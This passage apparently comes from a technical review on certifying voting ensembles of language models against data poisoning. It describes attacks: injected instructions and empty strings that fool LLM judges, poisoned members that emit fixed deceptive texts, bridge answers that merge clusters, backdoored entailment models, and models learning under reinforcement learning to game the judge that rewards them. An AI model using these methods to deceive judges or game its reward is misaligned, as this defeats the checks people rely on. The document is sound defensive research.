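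Newer judges do better against known strings. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven judges on 14 kinds of empty or deceptive reply to mathematics problems. A small specialised judge called xVerify accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems, and the recent general-purpose model Qwen3.6 was vulnerable to essentially one kind.

Accuracy on normal answers was a poor guide to this resistance. One judge in the same study accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems. The model it was trained from accepted the brace on only 13%, though it was less accurate on ordinary answers. A defender therefore has to test a judge directly against hostile text. A judge that passes a test on fixed strings may still accept new ones that an attacker finds by searching.

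An attacker can also include text aimed at the judge, such as an instruction to declare the answers equivalent. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) appended optimised text to one of two competing responses and changed the judge's decision more than 30% of the time. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared a broader range of attacks and found that a combination of several simple ones worked best across judges. It gave search-based attacks a fixed computing budget, so an attacker with more compute might do better.

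*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review that covers this comparison, reports that the wording of the judge's prompt alone can change its robustness by up to 40 percentage points, and that attacks succeeded more often on tasks such as translation than on mathematics and logic. Most of these judges rated quality, so the figures don't carry over directly to judging whether two answers mean the same thing. A small entailment model avoids this risk because it does not follow instructions.

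Some obvious defences are weak. Zhao and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority over five attempts sometimes made the problem worse. Using several different judges helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges have such overlapping errors that together they are worth about two independent votes.

Leaving out the question helped more. For Qwen2.5-72B, it cut the average acceptance rate for empty replies from 51% to 5% on one set of general questions, but only from 62% to 50% on another. But a clusterer often needs the question to interpret short answers.

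The judge also has to be independent of the ensemble's members. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), the model under evaluation judges whether its own answers match the reference. If an ensemble did the same, a captured member would judge its own answer.

### Which text the user sees

A malicious answer in the winning group doesn't need any votes of its own to reach the user. Suppose the group has seven honest answers and two malicious ones. If the system returns one of the nine at random, the user receives a malicious answer with probability 2/9, or about 22%. That probability is the same whether the group wins narrowly or unanimously. Over ten questions with the same split, the chance of at least one malicious answer is about 92%.

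| How the system chooses | Result with two malicious texts among nine |
|---|---|
| At random | Malicious 22% of the time |
| Earliest, shuffled order | Malicious 22% of the time |
| Earliest, fixed order | Malicious if a captured member comes first |
| Most common wording | Malicious if the two are identical and no two honest answers are |
| Most probable | Depends on which models supply the probabilities |
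| Most central | Depends on how far apart the answers are |
| Newly written from the group | Depends on the model that writes it |

Choosing the most common wording works well for short answers. If three of the seven honest members use the same words, the two malicious texts lose. In long replies, every honest answer is worded differently, so two identical malicious texts always win.

Choosing the most probable answer is risky if each answer's probability comes only from the member that wrote it. A member that has memorised a fixed reply assigns it a probability close to 1, while an honest member spreads its probability over many wordings. Averaging the probabilities over all members reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In an ensemble of nine, two captured members that assign the malicious text a probability of 1 give it an average of at least 0.22, and few honest answers longer than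 a few words are that probable.

The most central answer is the one with the smallest total distance to the others in its group. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers with K-medoids, a method that places such an answer at the centre of each group, though the paper uses the groups only to measure uncertainty. Centrality seems safe, because a malicious text should lie towards the edge. But identical copies support each other. Suppose the seven honest answers are all at distance *d* from one another, and the two malicious copies are at distance *x* from each honest answer. The total distances are

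honest answer: 6*d* + 2*x*; malicious answer: 7*x* + 0.

The malicious text is more central if 7*x* < 6*d* + 2*x*, or *x* < 1.2*d*. It can therefore be up to 20% further from the honest answers than they are from each other and still become the reply. Using the median distance instead of the total removes this advantage, because the one distance of zero doesn't affect the median. The malicious text then has to be closer to the honest answers than they are to each other, which a collision may well achieve.

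A system could instead have a language model write a new reply from all nine answers. If the model includes only what most of the answers support, it will leave out butter, which only two of them mention. But the model has to be clean, as with keyword counting, and here it also reads any instructions in the malicious texts.

### What a poisoner can make a member say

In all the attacks above, the attacker writes the deceptive text directly. A data poisoner has to teach a member to produce it, most simply as a fixed reply to a particular question or trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues showed that training data can teach this kind of conditional behavior when they poisoned models to write gibberish after a trigger.

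Lyu and colleagues come closer to what a poisoner would need, because they planted strings that deceive judges. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples, after replacing some of the correct answers with 14 deceptive strings. Each string appeared in 6, 24 or 80 examples (0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the data). Before this training, only 19 of almost 175,000 replies contained any such pattern. Afterwards, the model produced a string more often if it had been more common in the training data, and the reported figures imply that at least one appeared in 3.7% or more of the replies to a set of problems.

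They spread the strings over unrelated problems, so the model used them occasionally on all kinds of problems. A poisoner targeting one question could attach the text to that question alone, which would probably make the member give it much more reliably. Members of a partition ensemble also train on little data. In Ghitu and Wicker's tool-choosing ensemble, each member had 100 examples, so four poisoned ones would match the highest dose.

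Reinforcement learning can strengthen a planted habit. Lyu and colleagues then trained their models with a judge's approval as the only reward. On hard problems, at least one planted string became much more common in 12 of 21 runs, while none of the strings did in three runs where they had not been planted. If developers train the members with the same judge that later groups their answers, a few poisoned examples might be enough for a member to learn during training how to deceive the clusterer.

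It is much harder for a member to adapt to the other members' answers, because it is given the question but not their answers. In Xu and Ounis's tests, some of the agents read the honest proposals before corrupting their own reasoning. The poisoner has to choose the text before training and can't correct it afterwards. A collision against one sentence may fail against a paraphrase, and a string of gibberish may stop working if the member gets a few tokens wrong. To split the honest votes evenly, the poisoner would also have to know how many members will use each wording.

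However, many factual answers are easy to predict, for example by asking the public model that the members started from. The prediction may not need to be exact. The attacker studied by Zhang, Yao and colleagues knew which question a user would ask but not how the user would phrase it, and the attacks still succeeded 30% to 92% of the time without a defence. To add something harmful to the true answer, an attacker needs to know only that answer, and writing an empty reply that matches everything doesn't require knowing the answer at all.

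The questions whose answers are easiest to predict are also the easiest to defend. If most honest members write "Elizabeth I", exact matching works, and an answer with an extra clause is noticeably longer. Long advice is harder for the poisoner to predict, so a precisely calculated collision is less likely to work. It is still the more worrying case, because the clusterer has to group answers that differ in detail, and a harmful addition can pass as one of those differences.

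No published experiment seems to have carried out the whole attack, from poisoning the training data to misleading the clusterer to producing a malicious reply. Experiments have planted deceptive strings in a model and have deceived an embedding model or a judge, but in separate systems. It is still an inference that a poisoned member would reproduce a text precisely enough to pass a strict two-way test on a question the poisoner chose, and this is probably the weakest step in the attack.

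## What can be guaranteed when votes are grouped by meaning?

A certificate has to hold even if the poisoner can carry out every step of the attack, so it can't rely on how hard it is to make a member write a particular text. The guarantee depends on how the system counts the answers. If the system labels each answer without reference to the others, a margin of 2*k* + 1 is still safe. If it ranks answers by how many others match them, safety also depends on how many honest answers a harmful text can match, and no test can establish that number. If it groups all the answers together, vote counts alone can't guarantee the result. These results follow from elementary counting, though no published theorem appears to state them for a partition ensemble.

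### Labelling each answer separately

Suppose a fixed rule turns each answer into a label, such as "Elizabeth I" or "other", using only the question and that one answer, and the system then counts the labels. Capturing a member can change only that member's answer and label. At most, one label loses a vote and another gains one, as with digits, so a margin of 2*k* + 1 is safe against *k* captured members.

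The certificate is correct even if the rule mislabels some answers, but the errors can reduce the protection. Suppose 14 of 20 members give the right answer and 6 agree on a wrong one. The right answer leads by 8 votes, so it still wins if three members are captured. If the rule mislabels three of the right answers as "other", the count becomes 11 right, 6 wrong and 3 "other". The lead falls to 5 votes, so the right answer is safe against only two captured members.

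A bad rule can also produce a strong certificate for a useless result. In the earlier vote of 12 for "Elizabeth I", 10 for "Elizabeth II" and 3 for "Queen Elizabeth", a rule that keeps only the name "Elizabeth" gives all 25 answers the same label. That result is safe against 12 captured members, but the user can't tell from it which queen the members meant.

The labeller can be a language model, but a captured member can then put instructions to it in an answer. If the system labels each answer in a separate call, those instructions affect only that answer's label, and the proof already covers a poisoner who chooses that label. Labelling all the answers in one call would remove this protection. Using a list of possible labels that a model draws up after reading the answers would also remove it, because a poisoned answer could change the list and therefore the labels of honest answers.

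The rule must also give the same text the same label every time. When Xu, Ounis and colleagues encoded the same texts twice with the same encoder, the numbers differed by up to 3.6 × 10^−7. Such a small difference can change the label only if an answer is almost exactly on the boundary between two labels, but a proof still has to rule out that change. Rules that compare words exactly avoid the problem.

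*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) defends against a related attack by counting labels. Some AI agents store notes from past conversations and retrieve them later, so an attacker who talks to such an agent can leave a false note that affects other users. Sharma's system retrieves up to 20 notes and answers the question five times, each time from five random notes. A judge labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins.

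In one run of 15 scenarios with a single false note, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the system counted identical strings. Each honest answer received only one vote, as many of them admitted ignorance in different words. When the system instead counted labels for the same answers, the attack succeeded 13.3% of the time. That result was lucky, since the rate over 450 trials with ten honest notes was 37.8%. With a larger store, from which the system retrieved the full 20 notes, the rate fell to 8.0%.

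Sharma also calculated an upper limit for that last case. The false note enters a given selection with probability 5/20, or 25%, and the chance that it enters at least three of the five selections is 10.4%. This calculation overlooks ties, since two malicious answers can share first place if the other three divide two to one between "correct" and "neither". In tests with reworded false notes and the smaller store, the attack's success rate exceeded this limit by just under two percentage points, whether there were one, two or three notes. Sharma treats the excess as sampling error, but ties may have contributed. The 2*k* + 1 condition avoids this problem because it compares the leading label with its closest rival instead of with half the votes.

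If a judge could already recognise malicious answers, the system could discard them without a vote. So a voting ensemble would need more neutral labels, such as the spending limit each answer states.

### Extracting a short answer

The simplest label is a short answer that each member writes itself. The system lowercases these answers, removes punctuation and counts identical strings. Because each member does its own labelling, the system needs no shared labeller, and a captured member can corrupt only its own label. The tool names in Ghitu and Wicker's ensemble work this way.

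If the members write only prose, a program can extract a short answer from each reply. Pishehvar and colleagues did this to group the answers that named Canberra but added different invented details. They also tested voting on extracted answers with a one-billion-parameter model and 250 school mathematics problems. The model's most common answer was right 31% of the time with three samples per problem, 36% with five and 39% with ten.

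Pishehvar and colleagues still grouped the extracted answers by two-way entailment, so one extracted answer could affect how the others were grouped. To get a certificate, a defender would have to replace that step with exact matching. "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" would then count as separate answers unless the clean-up rule turned them into the same string.

Long advice can't be reduced to one short answer, but a defender could break it into a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. For a mild burn, the system might ask whether each reply recommends running water and whether it recommends a bandage. Each question is a separate vote over two labels. If every vote has a margin of at least 2*k* + 1, all the results are safe at once, because each is safe whichever *k* members the poisoner captures. If the system builds its reply from prewritten sentences for the winning items, the reply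 can mention butter only if butter is on the list. But someone has to write the list without using the members' answers, and the user won't see useful advice that isn't on it.

### What the label leaves unprotected

A certificate for a label doesn't cover the rest of the answer. "Cool the burn under running water, then rub in butter" might get the same label as the honest advice. Sharma's system returns the first full answer with the winning label, so an ensemble using this rule could return the advice about butter even after a unanimous vote for running water.

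Xu, Ounis and colleagues measured a similar failure. In ten rounds, the two bad agents gave the same verdict as most honest agents but corrupted the reasoning. The protocol certified a verdict in all ten rounds, and the group of proposals behind each verdict included corrupted reasoning.

A system can keep poisoned text out of its reply by returning only the label or a prewritten text for it. It could also have a clean model write a reply from the question and the winning label, without access to the members' texts. If it returns the answer of a random member that voted for the label, the chance that the text is poisoned is at most *k*, the number of captured members, divided by the number of votes for the label. With 15 votes and three captured members, the chance is at most 20%.

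### Ranking answers by pairwise support

Some answers are hard to label but easy to compare with each other. For these, a system can skip grouping and count how many submitted answers match each answer, including itself. This count is the answer's pairwise support, and the system returns the answer with the most support.

Changing one member's answer adds or removes at most one match with any other member's answer, so it changes that answer's support by at most one. If A and B are honest answers from members the poisoner does not capture, capturing *k* other members can therefore lower A's support by at most *k* and raise B's by at most *k*. A still beats B if its lead was at least 2*k* + 1. This argument doesn't need matching to be transitive, because it compares A and B with each of the other answers separately.

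A poisoned text is a different kind of rival because it wasn't in the clean vote and can collect support of its own. Let *e* be the largest number of honest answers that any harmful text can match. If all *k* captured members submit matching texts, each has a support of at most *e* + *k*. Suppose A had a support of *s* before the attack. It still has at least *s* − *k*, so it beats every harmful text if

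*s* − *k* > *e* + *k*, that is, if *s* ≥ 2*k* + *e* + 1.

With 20 members, two of them captured, the condition gives these values:

| Honest answers a harmful text can match (*e*) | Harmful text's greatest support | Support A needs before the attack | A's least support afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 9 | 11 | 14 | 12 |

If *e* is 0, support from 5 of the 20 members is enough to protect the honest answer. If *e* is 9, 14 members must support it. If *e* is above 15, even unanimous support is not enough.

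The definition of *e* must cover only harmful texts, because a poisoner can always copy the leading honest answer and match everything it matches, and returning that copy does no damage. The guarantee is therefore a form of validity that rules out harmful texts but doesn't fix the exact wording of the result. Since *e* doesn't cover honest mistakes either, the correct answer also needs a lead of 2*k* + 1 over any wrong honest answer.

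### When the leading text comes from a captured member

The poisoner could capture the member that wrote A, which would remove A from the vote. The guarantee therefore requires at least *k* + 1 members whose answers each have a clean support of 2*k* + *e* + 1, so that at least one of those answers survives. This condition is usually easy to meet. If 14 answers all match each other, each has a support of 14, and the poisoner can remove only two of them.

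The defender sees only the answers after any attack and can't tell whether the leading text came from a captured member. But a harmful text has a support of at most *e* + *k*, so a leading text with a support of at least *e* + *k* + 1 is not harmful in the sense used to define *e*. In the example with two captured members, the leading text needs a support of at least 3, 6 or 12 when *e* is 0, 3 or 9, respectively.

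A weaker guarantee holds for any *e*. If the leading text has a support of *s*, at least *s* − *k* uncaptured members wrote answers that match it. With a support of 14 and two captured members, at least 12 uncaptured members wrote matching answers. How useful this is to the user depends on what the test accepts as a match. A loose test could match all 12 answers with the one that adds butter.

Pairwise support stops the earlier attack that split ten right answers into two groups of five. The nine remaining honest answers still match each other, so each has support of at least 9, compared with 6 for the wrong answer. But the attack that used "Queen Elizabeth" as a bridge still works, because that text matches nine honest answers and has support of 10, while "George VI" has 8. With *k* = 1 and *e* = 9, the correct answer would have needed support of 12 before the attack, but it had only 9.

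Vague answers have this advantage even without an attack. In the vote of 12, 10 and 3, if the test matches "Queen Elizabeth" with both specific answers, they have supports of 15 and 13, and "Queen Elizabeth" wins with a support of 25.

### Why tests cannot establish *e*

A defender can write thousands of harmful texts and count how many honest answers each one matches, but the highest count is only a lower bound on *e*. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen texts gets through, the defender can calculate a statistical upper limit on the share of similar texts that would. That limit doesn't rule out an attack, because the poisoner doesn't choose at random and needs only one text that gets through.

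An encoder that detects one kind of attack well can do much worse on another. The one that Xu, Ounis and colleagues used separated malicious from honest texts almost perfectly on an earlier set of attacks that all changed the verdict, with a ranking score of 99.5%. On the attacks described above, which corrupted only the reasoning, it scored 62% to 74%. An earlier version of their paper also wrongly credited the protocol's semantic filter with keeping attackers out. Every attacker that could read the honest proposals had chosen a different verdict, so none of their texts reached the filter.

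Proofs of robustness to small edits don't solve the problem either. Such a proof might show that changing three words of a known malicious text can't turn a non-match into a match, but the poisoner can submit a text worded entirely differently from every tested one. The benchmark accuracies that Shen and colleagues cite for their entailment model have the same limitation, because they are averages over texts the poisoner didn't write.

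Sharma presents a theorem that no fixed filter can certify safety using only a text's content and the question. The proof adds a false claim to a long text on the right topic, which barely changes the embedding, so the text passes any similarity threshold. This is a good argument against filters based on embeddings, but the theorem is too broad as stated. A filter that admits only texts from a fixed list of true statements also uses only content, and no false text can pass it.

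As the exception shows, a defender can sometimes know *e*. With exact matching, *e* is 0 for every harmful string that no honest member writes. If the system accepts only answers from a finite list, a defender can calculate *e* exactly by comparing every harmful entry with the honest answers. With 5,000 entries and 20 honest answers, a two-way entailment test needs at most 200,000 runs. For unrestricted prose, the defender has to assume a value for *e*.

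### Grouping all the answers together

When a clusterer groups all the answers jointly, there is no general limit on how much one captured member can change the groups. For example, if the clusterer is a language model that reads 25 answers at once, a captured member can add an instruction to treat every answer as different. If the model follows it, a unanimous vote becomes 25 single votes. No margin rules this out, because the vote counts before the attack don't determine how the clusterer will respond to a new text.

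A defender can restore a guarantee by proving how sensitive the clusterer is. Suppose that changing one member's answer can never change the number of votes for any meaning by more than *c*, whatever the other answers are. If the leader has *a* votes and the runner-up *b*, then *k* changes leave at least *a* − *ck* and at most *b* + *ck*, so the leader is safe if

*a* − *b* ≥ 2*ck* + 1.

Separate labelling has *c* = 1. If a clusterer had *c* = 3, the earlier vote of 15 to 8 to 2 would withstand one captured member, instead of the three it withstands with separate labelling. The bound has to hold for every set of answers, including partly poisoned ones, because the second change is made to a vote that already includes the first.

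Biggio and colleagues called in 2013 for theoretical bounds on the effect of single attack points, but the available results don't provide a useful *c*. The k-means bound from Ackerman and colleagues gives no guarantee when one group holds most of the votes. Ackerman and colleagues also showed that the weakness of linkage methods extends to any method that must form a fixed number of groups and always finds clearly separated groups when they exist. Trimmed k-means, an existing remedy, discards a chosen fraction of the points, but in a vote it might also discard honest answers with unusual wording.

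Average sensitivity, which measures how much a grouping changes on average when one random item is removed, is easier to bound. *Average Sensitivity of Hierarchical k-Median Clustering* (2025) proves that single linkage can be very sensitive on badly structured data but has low average sensitivity on data with clear groups. A poisoner, however, chooses which answer to change and what to replace it with, so a bridge answer can do much more damage than removing a random answer does on average.

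The other option is to compute the worst case for each vote. There are infinitely many possible texts, but if a clusterer relies only on pairwise verdicts, a poisoned text affects the result only through which other answers it matches. With 20 members and one captured, there are 20 choices of captured member and 2^19 possible patterns of matches for each, or about 10 million cases, and a computer can check them all. With two captured members, there are about 26 trillion cases.

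Repeated wordings make the search much smaller. If the honest answers use only three wordings, a poisoned text can match them in just eight possible patterns. For larger searches, a defender could try mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method that Ghitu and Wicker used to certify many prompts together.

This calculation allows for every pattern of matches, so it needs no estimate of *e*. It also shows which grouping rules are worth using. Grouping by connected components fails whenever the members' answers have more than one meaning, while the rule that minimises disagreement could pass.

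### The clusterer as a trusted part

The ensemble members train on separate data but share one entailment model or encoder, so an attacker who poisons it can affect every comparison. The budget *k* doesn't limit this damage.

*Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes planting a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, in classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, language models also used to build entailment models. On one dataset, poisoning 3% of the training examples made the backdoor work every time, and on another, 1% was enough. Accuracy on normal text hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack. Classifiers built on an older method, Doc2Vec, were harder to attack, but attacks still succeeded more than 75% of the time when at least 10% of the examples were poisoned.

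The attacker may not need access to the defender's training data. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), describes attackers who alter a pretrained model's weights and then distribute the model. It also covers an attack triggered by a grammatical structure, which a filter for strange words would miss. *MBTSAD* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors from language models, cites a backdoor that attackers insert during pretraining and that isn't tied to any particular task. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) describes research on backdoors in embedding models as still at an early stage.

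None of these experiments tested an attack on an entailment model used in a vote. But an entailment model is also a text classifier, so it could plausibly learn to output "entailment" whenever a trigger appears in either text. If a captured member then included the trigger in its answer, that answer would pass the two-way test against every honest answer, and *e* would equal the number of honest answers.

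A backdoored labeller does less damage if the trigger appears only in a captured member's answer, because only that answer's label changes. A trigger in the user's question could change all the labels together. The margin proof doesn't cover this, since it compares a clean vote with a poisoned one under the same labeller.

Asking members for short answers and matching them exactly removes the shared model. For longer texts, Xu, Ounis and colleagues recommend replacing their 442-megabyte encoder with the word-overlap test, which uses no trained model, although a poisoner may still be able to defeat it. A defender could also train several entailment models on separate data and let them vote on each pair. With 15 models, poisoning four could not reverse a 12-to-3 vote. However, the poisoner could target the closest votes, and if all 15 started from the same pretrained model, a backdoor in that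 model could affect them all.

### Declining to answer

A system that counts labels can refuse to answer unless the observed margin is at least 2*k* + 1. Any answer it returns is then the one the clean vote would have produced, though the poisoner may still be able to make it refuse.

Capturing *k* members can reduce the margin by 2*k*. To be sure of answering under attack, the system therefore needs a clean margin of at least (2*k* + 1) + 2*k*, or 4*k* + 1. The vote of 15 to 8 to 2 has a margin of 7, just enough for a system that allows for three captured members to answer. If the poisoner captures one member and moves that vote from the leader to the runner-up, the margin falls to 5 and the system refuses to answer, even though three captured members could not have changed the winner.

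Xu, Ounis and colleagues measured how often their protocol reached a decision as they raised the required lead. Two of the ten agents were bad, and each figure is a percentage of 50 claims.

| Required lead | Bad agents write without seeing other proposals | Bad agents read the honest proposals first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 88 | 92 |
| 2 votes | 86 | 84 |
| 3 votes | 72 | 64 |

A lead of three guarantees that the verdict is the most common one among the honest agents. In the tests, the verdict met this standard even when the protocol required a lead of only one, so the extra refusals from requiring three prevented no observed mistakes. But the tests covered only 50 claims, so Xu, Ounis and colleagues put the upper limit on the true error rate at 5.8%. The attackers were also not trying to find the protocol's worst case.

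The partition defence would require a lead of five. The honest agents were unanimous on 40% of the claims, where their eight votes against the bad agents' two would give a lead of six. If even one honest agent disagreed, the bad agents could vote with it and reduce the lead to 7 − 3 = 4. If an attacker always did this, the system could decide only the unanimous 40%.

The defence also depends on what happens after a refusal. Pishehvar and colleagues send a question to a larger model when a small model's answers disagree. On the mathematics problems, sending 56% of the questions to a model with about 12 times as many parameters raised accuracy from 37% to 53%, compared with 48% for the larger model alone. In a poisoned ensemble, though, an attacker could create disagreement to force a question onto the larger model. If that model was trained on all the data, the partition defence would not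 cover its answer.

Refusing to answer when the margin is thin doesn't fix a joint clusterer, because the poisoner may be able to create a wide margin. Suppose 10 of 25 members give the right answer and the other 15 split equally among five wrong ones, so the right answer leads by 7. The poisoner captures one of the ten and makes it write a bridge that joins all five wrong answers. With connected components, the merged group wins 16 to 9, also a margin of 7. A system that allowed for one captured member would require a margin of only 3, so it would return a wrong answer.

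### The designs compared

All the designs below assume the poisoner can capture at most *k* members. If a design relies on a shared model, its guarantee also assumes that nobody has poisoned that model.

| Design | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching, as in Ghitu and Wicker | Nothing further | The same string wins if the margin is at least 2*k* + 1 | Votes from honest members who use other wordings |
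| Separate labels, as in Sharma's verdict count | A fixed rule labels each answer without using the others | The same label wins if the margin is at least 2*k* + 1 | Protection for the rest of the text, and votes that the rule mislabels |
| Pairwise support | No harmful text matches more than *e* honest answers | No harmful text wins if a surviving honest answer had a clean support of at least 2*k* + *e* + 1 | Certainty, since *e* is unknown for free text, and specific answers when vague ones match more |
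| Contradiction graph, as in Shen and colleagues | At most a fifth of the answers are malicious, and comparison errors are rare and independent | The largest consistent set very probably contains no malicious answer if there are enough answers | Protection against harmful answers that contradict nothing |
| Centre of the embeddings | A ball of known radius holds more than half of the answers even after *k* changes | The result moves by at most a calculated distance | A clear link between distance and meaning |
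| Joint clusterer, no proof of sensitivity | Nothing further | Nothing, whatever the margin | Any certificate based on counts |
| Joint clusterer, proven sensitivity *c* | One changed answer alters any count by at most *c* | The same meaning wins if the margin is at least 2*ck* + 1 | Protection against more captured members when *c* is large |
| Separate labels with refusal | A fixed rule labels each answer without using the others | Every label returned is the clean winner | Answers to close votes, which a single captured member may be able to block |
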